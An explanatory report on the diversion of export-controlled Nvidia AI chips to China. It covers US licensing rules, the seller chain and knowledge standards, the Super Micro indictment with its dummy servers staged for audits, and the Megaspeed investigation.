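# Complicity of server makers, distributors and data-center operators in AI chip diversion

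## How AI servers are sold and what sellers must check

AI chip diversion is the movement of export-controlled AI chips to a country or user barred by US export rules, usually after a sale that looks lawful. Companies use these chips by the thousand to train and run AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and they usually ship inside complete servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted their sale to China under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) since October 2022 and has widened the controls in steps. When BIS (2023) first tightened them, it said the purpose was to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military.

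Several prosecutions in 2025 and 2026 involve ordinary commercial firms, and prosecutors say that insiders at some of those firms helped divert the chips. An insider here is someone who works for a firm in the legitimate sales channel, or for the data center named as the destination, and can influence approvals, records or access. The best-known American case is the 2026 indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, a large maker of AI servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants across five federal cases at the start of December 2026. Some had pleaded guilty or received judgments, and in one case a court had excluded key evidence. Most defendants have not stood trial, so much of the public record is accusation.

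### From chip designer to data center

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways customers buy AI servers. Some order from Nvidia itself, and others go to a server maker, for example Dell, HPE, Gigabyte, Lenovo or Super Micro. Many buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from a distributor. The distributor seldom meets the final customer, because finding customers is the reseller's job. There are only a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, while resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

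The table follows one server down the longest route. Firms differ in how they divide the work, so it gives the usual arrangement.

| Firm | Who approves the sale | Which records it holds | Who can reach the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | Sales and compliance staff, who decide which firms get chips | Chip serial numbers and the firm that bought each batch | Manufacturing and freight contractors |
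| Server maker | Sales managers bring in the order; compliance staff can hold or release it | Server serial numbers, the file on the customer, export filings for goods it ships abroad | Assembly and warehouse staff, later the service engineers |
| Distributor | Its own sales and compliance staff | Purchase and resale invoices, shipping documents | Warehouse staff, if the goods pass through its warehouse |
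| Reseller | A manager, in a small firm perhaps the owner alone | The contract with the final customer and the delivery address | Its warehouse staff and its freight forwarder |
| Data center | Its managers accept delivery and may sign a statement of use | Lease, rack map, receiving log, inventory | Facility staff and anyone they let in |

No firm on this route sees all of it. The server maker knows what it built and whom it billed, but normally only the people at a data center in Malaysia know whether the server is in a particular rack there. The server maker has a similar gap internally, because the salesperson talks to the customer every week while the compliance officer works mostly from what the sales department forwards.

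The US government also has only partial information. Before a shipment leaves the country, the exporter or its freight forwarder must declare electronically what is being sent and to whom, and BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can all read the filing. Avellar and Grunewald point out that such filings, like licence applications, show cumulative shipments rather than the current stock at a site. The EAR's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS requires these logs, along with reports twice a year, only from data centers it has approved in advance under a special programme. To find out where a given server is, an official must ask the data center or inspect the site.

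### Which sales need a licence

BIS defines the controlled chips by their performance. Its control list has one entry for the chips (3A090), one for computers that contain them (4A090), and related entries for other products that contain them. Nvidia's A100 and H100, two widely used data-center chips, fall under these controls. Anyone sending them to China needs a licence.

Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider some of those applications case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the chip's memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" must be below 21,000. The second figure combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B300 is too powerful. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of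 a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships of it to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties do not use the chips over a network.

Sales to other countries followed different rules, and these explain why so many of the alleged routes run through Southeast Asia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) sets out the sequence:

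- From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applied wherever in the world the company took delivery.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration folded this requirement into a licence requirement for the whole world, known as the AI Diffusion Rule.
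- In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- On 31 May 2026, after exporters had asked, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers had stayed in force throughout.

The remaining test was who the buyer was. A server maker in early 2026 might have had three prospective customers in Kuala Lumpur. It would have needed a licence to sell to a subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, but not to a Malaysian-owned reseller supplying a Malaysian data center, because the destination itself required none. A second Malaysian-owned reseller, secretly planning to send the servers on to Shenzhen, would have presented the same papers as the honest one. The onward shipment was illegal without a licence, and so was the original sale for anyone who knew of the plan, but the seller did not have to submit the sale to a US licensing officer for review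 beforehand. According to EconoTimes, the goods in a Los Angeles case were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and left the United States with paperwork that appeared valid, and prosecutors said that neither destination needed a licence at the time.

BIS had meanwhile shifted more of the monitoring to sellers. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary of the May 2025 decision, describes a move toward helping the industry monitor itself. That month, BIS issued three guidance documents to help exporters recognise diversion risks and comply with the remaining controls. This approach suited an agency with a small staff, but it depended on sellers wanting to find diversion.

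A defendant who supplied a Chinese company's overseas branch in late 2025 could argue that the 2023 requirement was confusing, and exporters did ask BIS about it, which lends the argument some support. The same argument seems unlikely to help someone accused of sending servers into China itself, where the need for a licence was never in doubt.

### The November 2026 licence rule

In November 2026 BIS closed much of the gap for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considers to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries. The requirement covers resales as well as exports, so a Singaporean firm needs a licence to ship servers to Thailand, and a Malaysian firm needs one to hand them to another Malaysian firm.

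A seller needs no licence to supply a company abroad if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster's legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) specifies that the American company must be the final recipient or the end user, meaning the organisation that will operate the chips. An American reseller in the middle of the chain therefore does not exempt a sale to a Malaysian data center. News reports have tended to shorten the rule to an exemption for American "buyers", which leaves out this condition.

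In its press release, dated 15 November, BIS (2026) unusually credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, the date most accounts give for the announcement. The rule was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it was binding from that day, with comments open until 19 January 2027, although Ang (2026) called the controls a proposal in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. Some shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period.

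A government official now examines each sale to a non-American data center in one of the five countries before the servers leave, whereas until November only the companies themselves approved these sales. But the official relies on an application whose facts come from the seller and the buyer. Sales under the exemption require no application, so much depends on whether the stated American parent really owns the recipient and whether the recipient keeps the chips. Other third countries stay outside the new requirement unless the Commerce Secretary adds them. In the same rule, BIS warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The rule also restricts large-scale renting of computing power to Chinese companies, which is relevant to the dispute over the cloud company Megaspeed.

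Ang reported that Singapore responded by defending its reputation as a business hub and saying it did not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and consulting its industry. A few days before the announcement, Malaysia had begun checking with its customs officers whether chips brought into the country had since left, which import records alone would not show.

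The rule does not apply retroactively. The conduct in the Super Micro indictment predates it, so the charges concern the alleged movement of servers to China, not the new requirement for the five countries.

### What counts as knowing

Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless the companies had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them.

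The EAR define knowledge broadly. According to the definition BIS quoted in a 2004 notice, it includes certainty that a fact exists and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. In the same notice, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition, which would have made it easier to hold sellers responsible for what a sensible colleague would have realised. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the wording in force since 1996 still applies. Under that wording, a seller who should have noticed a problem but did not may not count as having knowledge of it.

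Under BIS's published guidance on this standard, a seller should first check whether the transaction shows any red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. Examples include an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs and a request for a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. For an AI server, that could be a cooling system that the named building cannot supply. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire before going on with the sale.

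The guidance also forbids self-blinding, which is deliberately avoiding information that would show a sale to be unlawful. Avellar and Grunewald cite its example of a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. Without such a ban, a company could avoid learning about unlawful sales and then use its ignorance as a defence. BIS states that the guidance does not change the EAR, so overlooking a red flag is not a separate offence, but it can be evidence of what the seller knew. A salesperson who saw three red flags and asked about none of them will have trouble persuading a jury that the diversion came as a surprise.

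The EAR forbid false statements and the concealment of material facts in export documents and in investigations. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), this covers statements made to officials "indirectly through any other person", so an employee who gives the company's own export clerk false information, knowing that the clerk will copy it into a filing, can fall under that provision. BIS can impose civil penalties for shipping without a required licence regardless of what the seller knew, but a criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

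US export law also applies to firms outside the United States. US agencies describe this principle as "the law follows the goods". A reseller in Singapore that sends an Nvidia server to China without a licence breaks American law even if it has no American office, employee or owner. BIS can fine such a firm on its own authority. To put a person on trial, the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then an arrest or extradition, which depends on where the person is and whether the government there will cooperate. Getting evidence poses the same difficulty because the reseller's contracts and delivery notes are in its own office. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can follow chips through foreign companies in practice without formal agreements between governments. They think document checks are most practical for showing that American firms and their subsidiaries are not selling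 directly to forbidden customers.

### Four degrees of involvement

"Complicity" covers a wide range of conduct, and dividing it into four degrees makes cases easier to compare. A deceived person makes the inquiries the circumstances call for but gets false answers. A careless person overlooks a red flag, or fails to follow it up, without suspecting that the goods are going to a forbidden destination. A wilfully blind person thinks diversion is probable and avoids finding out. A knowing person has been told of the diversion, or is almost certain of it, and goes ahead. The EAR do not use these labels, but their definition of knowledge includes both actual knowledge and wilful blindness.

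The following invented sale passes through all four. In early 2026 a sales manager at a server maker receives an order for 40 AI servers from a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller supplies a false lease for space in a data center near Johor Bahru and a signed statement, also false, that the servers will stay there. The manager passes both documents to the compliance department, which telephones the data center, and a friend of the reseller who works there confirms the lease. The manager is deceived, although she has asked what a seller ought to ask and nothing looks odd.

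Three months later the reseller orders 200 more servers. The lease in her file is for a room with enough power for about 50, but she never compares the two numbers, and it hasn't occurred to her that the servers might be somewhere else. She is careless, and if the matter came out at this point, her employer would have to answer awkward questions about its procedures.

Then a service engineer mentions that someone in China phoned to ask for spare parts and gave the serial number of one of the original 40 servers. The manager now thinks the servers are probably in China. She tells the engineer to drop the subject and asks the reseller to stop copying her on delivery messages. The EAR treat this self-blinding as knowledge.

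Eventually the reseller says outright that the next shipment is for a customer in Shenzhen and asks her to describe it to compliance as Malaysian, and she does.

The company's purchase orders and end-use statements are much the same for the first shipment as for the last. The evidence of the manager's state of mind is in a conversation with an engineer and a request about email. Prosecutors therefore look for messages, recordings and cooperative witnesses to show a person's degree of complicity. That degree applies to each person rather than to the firm, so at the end of this story the manager is a knowing participant while her colleagues in compliance are still deceived.

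### The checks

BIS has neither the money nor the technology to verify every sale itself, in the view of Avellar and Grunewald, even though the administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027. Sellers and outside auditors therefore carry much of the load. These are the checks that the cases put to the test, directly or by implication:

- In a customer check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, the seller investigates who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods, all before the sale goes through.
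- In a documentation check, an auditor or official traces a sample of chips through contracts, invoices, air waybills and the receiving site's intake records.
- Deployment records, such as leases, rack maps and inventories, are the data center's own account of which servers stand where.
- In a company audit, the seller's compliance staff or a hired auditor visits the customer and counts the servers.
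- Post-shipment verification is a visit by US officials, who compare the equipment and its serial numbers with the paperwork.
- A remote video inspection does the same job over a live camera feed, either from fixed cameras or from a phone or camera that the data center's staff carry around on the inspector's instructions.
- Location verification is an electronic check in which a trusted computer at a known place, a landmark server, times a chip's signed replies to estimate how far away the chip can be.
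- A chip registry would be a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and declared location, against which officials could compare everything else.

The last two are still largely plans. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location verification, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously in March 2026 for the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of it for exported AI chips. Location verification works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it cannot locate a server in a crate.

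Avellar and Grunewald rate documentation checks as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. They rate customer checks and video inspections as medium and in-person visits as high. According to the Super Micro indictment, the accused men tried to defeat in-person visits by filling a site with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

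## Super Micro: executives accused of deceiving their own company's auditors

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the Super Micro indictment on 19 March 2026. That day, federal agents in California arrested two of the three defendants: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker who worked for it as a contractor. The third, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the company's Taiwan office, was at large. Prosecutors accuse the men of conspiring to send Super Micro's AI servers to China without licences and of hiding this from the company's compliance staff and the government. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

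The indictment refers to the company only as "the U.S. Manufacturer". Super Micro identified itself the same day in a press statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), which gave the three men's positions and noted that the company was not a defendant.

### The three men

Liaw helped found Super Micro in 1993. He later resigned, but according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, he returned as a consultant in 2021, became a senior vice president in 2022 and rejoined the board in late 2023. His department, business development, found customers and got them to order more. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors date the scheme from about October 2023, which is around the time he rejoined the board.

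Prosecutors call Chang a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, while the company calls him a sales manager in its statement. He worked in Taiwan, where many of the servers stopped on their way to the customer.

Sun was never a Super Micro employee and had no authority inside the company. Prosecutors called him a "fixer", a broker who arranged orders and helped conceal where the servers went. He could do things that an executive would have struggled to explain, such as spending a day handling boxes in a customer's warehouse. The indictment also mentions a second broker, "Broker-1", whom it does not charge.

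### From the order to China

The fullest official account is the press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. It sets out the alleged route in this order:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro.
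2. Company-1 placed the orders in its own name, as though it would operate the servers itself.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
4. The servers then went from Taiwan to Company-1, elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
5. Company-1, in consultation with the defendants, had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China.

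Much of the paperwork for the first four steps would have been accurate. Company-1 was a real customer that placed real orders, and Super Micro delivered the servers to it. The central lie was about the end user. Super Micro's staff could have confirmed the price, the payment and the delivery address without learning where the servers went a week later.

Prosecutors allege that two of the seller's own managers told the buyer what to order and then helped it deceive their colleagues, whereas in an ordinary diversion case the buyer deceives the seller. Prosecutors describe encrypted messages about how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China they should go, and how to keep the plan from the compliance team and US authorities.

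The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China. The government announced the charges just as it was starting to allow some sales of this kind, which The Next Web sees as ironic. But the alleged shipments came before that change, which does not cover the B200. Anyone selling H200s to China must still apply for a licence, the step that prosecutors accuse the men of avoiding.

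According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Company-1's payments passed through financial institutions in the Manhattan court's district. That probably helps explain why prosecutors there brought a case about a Californian company and its customers in Asia.

### Who was Company-1?

Prosecutors have described Company-1 only as a company based in Southeast Asia. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) identifies it as OBON Corp. of Bangkok and adds that OBON at one point ranked eleventh among Super Micro's customers by profitability. This identification is unconfirmed. Blockport is a minor website, and its article calls the intermediary unnamed but then says that the indictment identifies it as OBON. The headline also suggests that prosecutors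 indicted OBON, but the article says that US authorities had charged neither OBON nor Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as of 8 May 2026.

Blockport says other reports named Alibaba as one of the final buyers. Alibaba denied this and said it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and had never used restricted Nvidia chips in its data centers. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, a former chief executive of OBON, said he left OBON when he founded Siam AI, a Thai cloud company. He denied any link between Siam AI and the alleged conduct, and said Siam AI bought chips only for its own use. Blockport's article contains no reply from OBON.

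If Company-1 was a Thai-owned firm in Thailand, Super Micro needed no licence for most of 2024 and 2025 to supply it, so Super Micro's own compliance staff were the main obstacle.

### $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted

Nearly every account of the case includes two figures that news reports often confuse. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

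Prosecutors say that Company-1 made $2.5 billion of purchases at the defendants' direction and that "massive quantities" of servers went to China. They put a value only on the shipments of those few weeks, which amount to about a fifth of the purchases. AsiaOne goes further, describing the charge as conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. The true amount diverted could be much higher than a fifth, and the alleged purpose of the orders suggests that it was, but prosecutors have not given a total.

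The number of servers is also unclear. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes the head of the FBI's New York office as referring to "hundreds of servers", while the Manhattan prosecutors' version quotes him as saying "significant quantities". Both releases say that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers. A rough calculation also suggests thousands rather than hundreds. At a plausible price of $400,000 for a server with eight of these chips, $510 million would have bought about 1,275 servers and $2.5 billion about 6,250.

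The Next Web says the spring 2025 period lasted six weeks, but late April to mid-May is closer to three. At the assumed price, Company-1 would have had to receive, repack and send on roughly 60 servers a day. That volume requires a warehouse, a freight company and a steady supply of boxes, so a fair number of people must have handled the goods, whether or not they knew what was inside.

The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the timing. It was due to start applying on 15 May 2025, and BIS shelved it only days before. The deadline gave anyone shipping servers through Southeast Asia without licences a reason to hurry, but it gave honest buyers the same reason, so a rush of orders that spring would not by itself have looked suspicious.

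### Getting the orders past compliance

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments to the customer and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment. Blockport, citing trade records and company audits, reports that Super Micro paused shipments to OBON during an audit in October 2024 and later resumed them, with a surge in April and May 2025. This would fit the indictment's account if OBON is Company-1.

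A hold is an instruction not to release an order until someone has answered a question about it. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and undermine the reviews. Their positions could have helped them do this. A compliance officer who doubts an outside customer can refuse to ship until the customer satisfies her. If a co-founder who sits on the board vouches for the customer, she also has to decide whether to doubt someone who helps govern her own company. The published accounts do not describe what Liaw said or to whom, so it is not clear how much he relied on his rank and how much on false documents.

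The documents dealt with whether Company-1 had anywhere to put the servers. At the assumed price, $2.5 billion would buy more than 6,000 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, they would need over 60 megawatts before cooling, as much as a large data center uses. A company that could not identify such a data center was unlikely to be the end user.

Nonproarchive reports that Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases indicating that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. There would have been little reason to forge them unless the compliance team was comparing the size of the orders with the size of the site, or the defendants expected it to. Nobody made that comparison in the invented example of the sales manager and the Malaysian reseller.

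An outside buyer has to guess which forged documents will satisfy a server maker, but a manager who deals with the company's compliance staff every month knows what they accepted last time and what worries them now. He can also deliver the lease himself, so that they see it as something a colleague got from the customer.

If the allegations are true, the compliance staff were deceived rather than careless, at least in the incidents made public. They noticed the growth in orders, stopped shipments and sent auditors. The Next Web argues that export controls amount to an honour system because they depend on the buyer's declarations and on compliance teams that can be fooled. That fairly describes the first sale, but it leaves out the shipment holds. The company's controls raised doubts about the right customer, and its own managers allegedly dispelled them.

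### The company audit of August 2025

Super Micro's auditors were coming to Southeast Asia in August 2025 to see the servers from the spring, which prosecutors say had already been in China for months. A forged lease would not be enough for an in-person inspection, so the defendants allegedly gave the auditors something else to inspect.

Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Prosecutors have published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse Company-1 rented.

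The warehouse mattered because an auditor visiting a working data center would expect to find servers in racks, connected to power and a network, and giving off heat and noise. The story that the machines were waiting for installation gave a plausible reason for them to be silent and switched off.

The story was also odd for a cloud company, which earns nothing from servers in boxes while their AI chips lose value as newer ones come out. Construction delays do leave some buyers with equipment they cannot yet install. But a customer that keeps ordering more servers while hundreds of millions of dollars' worth sit idle is a red flag, even if every machine is there.

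The indictment alleges that Chang also prepared for audits by working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and by arranging for a "friendly" auditor. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, also reports that a defendant coordinated with a "friendly" auditor to avoid scrutiny of the data centers where the servers were supposed to be.

What the auditor did or knew is less certain. The Next Web writes that a company auditor who should have been on site was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the intermediary paid for. It links this to a different inspection from the one with the dummies. Blockport places a similar incident during the August 2025 visit to Thailand, when OBON is said to have paid for one auditor's off-site expenses. These may be two reports of one event, and the absent man may be the "friendly" auditor, but neither account establishes either point.

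Even if he was, several explanations remain. An auditor could accept a customer's hospitality out of laziness and leave the counting to others. He could suspect that something was wrong and stay out of the room, which would be wilful blindness. Or he could know that the servers were fake. His employer would receive the same audit report in each case. This indictment charges only Liaw, Chang and Sun.

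### The Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025

Four months later, the US Commerce Department also arranged to inspect the servers, in a post-shipment verification. Super Micro's staff could put a shipment on hold or drop a customer if they were dissatisfied, but a Commerce officer could start a criminal inquiry, and lying to the officer is itself an offence.

According to prosecutors, some of the August dummies were reused. Before the inspection, Sun and Broker-1 allegedly unpacked replicas at a warehouse rented by Company-1, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and boxes, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. The relabelling suggests that they expected the officer to bring a list of particular serial numbers rather than just count the servers.

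Sun also attended the inspection, or at least dealt with the officer during it. According to AsiaOne, the indictment alleges that he made false statements to the officer, who was checking on servers that had already gone to China. His presence helped the deception, because an officer with a question about a box would have been asking one of the men who had relabelled it.

Prosecutors say that the defendants staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, but they do not say whether the officer accepted them. He may have left satisfied, noticed something wrong, or known before he arrived that the servers were missing. Some people retelling the story assume that the replicas worked, but the charges do not depend on that, because an agreement to deceive an official is a crime whether or not he believes the lie.

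Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the Justice Department published stills that show two men among large cardboard boxes. Prosecutors identify them as Sun and Broker-1. The footage is the strongest evidence made public so far, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for moving serial-number stickers onto machines that do not work. By contrast, a false lease has to be traced to whoever wrote it, and a jury can read a message in more than one way. But the footage bears directly only on the two men in it. Liaw and Chang are not in the published stills, so prosecutors will need other evidence to show that they knew about the work in the warehouse.

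### How investigators found out

Prosecutors have not explained publicly what started the investigation. When they announced the charges, they credited the FBI's counterintelligence agents in New York, BIS and the Justice Department's national security lawyers, but did not say which first became suspicious. Blockport states that BIS uncovered the scheme and refers to trade records and company audits. That is plausible, since BIS can read export filings and Super Micro had audited the customer at least once, but no official account confirms it.

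Hindenburg Research, a firm that bets on falls in companies' share prices, had already published a report in 2024 accusing Super Micro of several kinds of misconduct, including export-control violations. The Next Web mentions the report as background and does not claim that it led investigators to Company-1.

Investigators eventually had the warehouse footage, messages from encrypted applications, and records of orders, payments and audits. Prosecutors have not said how they got the messages. Encryption protects messages while they travel between phones, but not from someone who obtains one of the phones or a participant who hands them over.

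The order of events also matters for judging the inspections. If the December visit exposed the scheme, the inspection worked despite a large effort to defeat it. If investigators already had the messages, the visit might have served mainly to record what the suspects would do. A grand jury returned the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection. That is a short time to build a case covering two years of orders, so the investigation was probably already under way in December.

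### The charges and the pleas

The case is number 1:26-cr-00100, before Judge Edgardo Ramos. The March indictment charged each man with three conspiracies:

- conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, with a maximum sentence of 20 years;
- conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States, with a maximum of five years;
- conspiracy to defraud the United States, also with a maximum of five years.

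Under American law, defrauding the United States includes obstructing a government agency's work by deceit, even if the government loses no money. The staged inspection closely fits that charge. All three offences require an agreement with at least one other person, so the case against each defendant depends mainly on what he knew and agreed to.

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported Liaw's plea, and Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* reported both pleas. Liaw was free on a $5 million bond, and the judge set the trial for 2 November.

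That date is outdated, though some accounts still give it. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported that Liaw's trial was moved to March 2027 at a hearing on 10 June. His lawyer had told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, and that the company's response could produce documents material to the defence. Fortune (2026) gave the same trial date in an August article on the board's own investigation. The subpoena indicates that a grand jury was still gathering evidence three months after the charges.

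Such documents could help either side. Emails about the holds would show who asked to remove them and what reasons he gave. If Liaw passed on Company-1's assurances and appeared to believe them, his lawyers could present him as a salesman deceived by brokers. That defence would be very difficult if he told compliance that Company-1 would operate the servers and, in the same week, discussed addresses in China with the brokers.

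Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026, pleading guilty to the three conspiracies in the indictment and to a fourth count, conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the March charges. Reports give slightly different dates because the plea became public a day later. AsiaOne attributes the news to a court filing on 9 October, and MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* refers to newly unsealed documents.

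The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives 8 September 2027 as Sun's sentencing date and says that any cooperation terms remain undisclosed. That date is eleven months after the plea and about six months after Liaw's trial should begin. Courts often postpone a cooperating witness's sentencing until he has testified, so the schedule is consistent with cooperation, but the delay could have other reasons.

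Sun's conviction establishes that he joined a criminal conspiracy to get servers to China, but not who else belonged to it. He could be guilty of conspiring with Broker-1 and Company-1's executives even if a jury acquitted Liaw. American courts also generally do not let prosecutors use one defendant's guilty plea as proof of another's guilt. The plea would probably not do Liaw much harm unless Sun testified about what Liaw told him, and Liaw's lawyers could then ask Sun what he hoped to gain from his deal.

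Liaw still denies the charges. He has left the board, and Super Micro has cut its ties with all three men. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Chang had not appeared in court by the time Sun entered his plea. He is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so if he is there, an American court may not be able to try him unless he leaves. The allegations about the leases, the auditors' access and the "friendly" auditor mostly concern him, so they may remain untested for longer than the rest of the case.

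## Megaspeed: renting out chips or moving them

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and signed agreements to sell computing services to an Alibaba subsidiary. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026, but no charges against it are publicly known, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nobody has publicly put dates or a dollar value on any shipments by Megaspeed to China, as prosecutors have in the Super Micro case.

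Much of the dispute is about whether Megaspeed let Chinese companies use chips in Malaysia over a network, which is called remote access, or shipped the chips to China. Until 19 November 2026, remote access was mostly lawful, while shipping the chips without a licence was a crime. A good deal of the evidence about Megaspeed is consistent with either.

### From 7Road to Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia

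Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese company that makes online games. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and later renamed. Its head in 2024 was Alice Huang, who was little known in the AI industry and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years.

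Megaspeed came to wide attention in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that it had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. According to APH Networks' summary of the report, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed had allegedly made the processors available to Chinese companies "or re-exported them to China". Those are very different allegations, and the headline's "smuggle" fits only the second. The newspaper relied on more than six current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies, who spoke anonymously because the investigation was not public, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). These people may well have known what investigators suspected, but their accounts did not establish that the suspicions could be proved.

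According to Cryptopolitan, by December 2025 the American investigation centred on whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China without licences and whether it was in practice a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration. If it was Chinese, its suppliers needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters rule, even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

The table separates these possibilities and adds one more, in which a Chinese-owned customer takes over servers without moving them.

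| What happens | US licence needed before 19 November 2026? | What an honest inspection would find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese company rents computing power and the servers stay in Malaysia | Generally no | Every server in its rack |
| A Chinese-owned company takes over the servers in Malaysia | Yes | Every server in its rack, perhaps under new management |
| Megaspeed itself has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Yes, for the original sale | Every server in its rack |
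| Someone ships the servers to China | Yes | Servers missing |

An inspector counting machines could detect only the shipment to China. Checking the other entries in the table requires records of contracts, ownership and user accounts, most of which the operator keeps.

### Megaspeed's orders and its contracts with Alibaba

Reuters has since reviewed internal records of Megaspeed's deals, with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion in all. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes the largest entries. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure what Megaspeed bought or earned. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the required licences.

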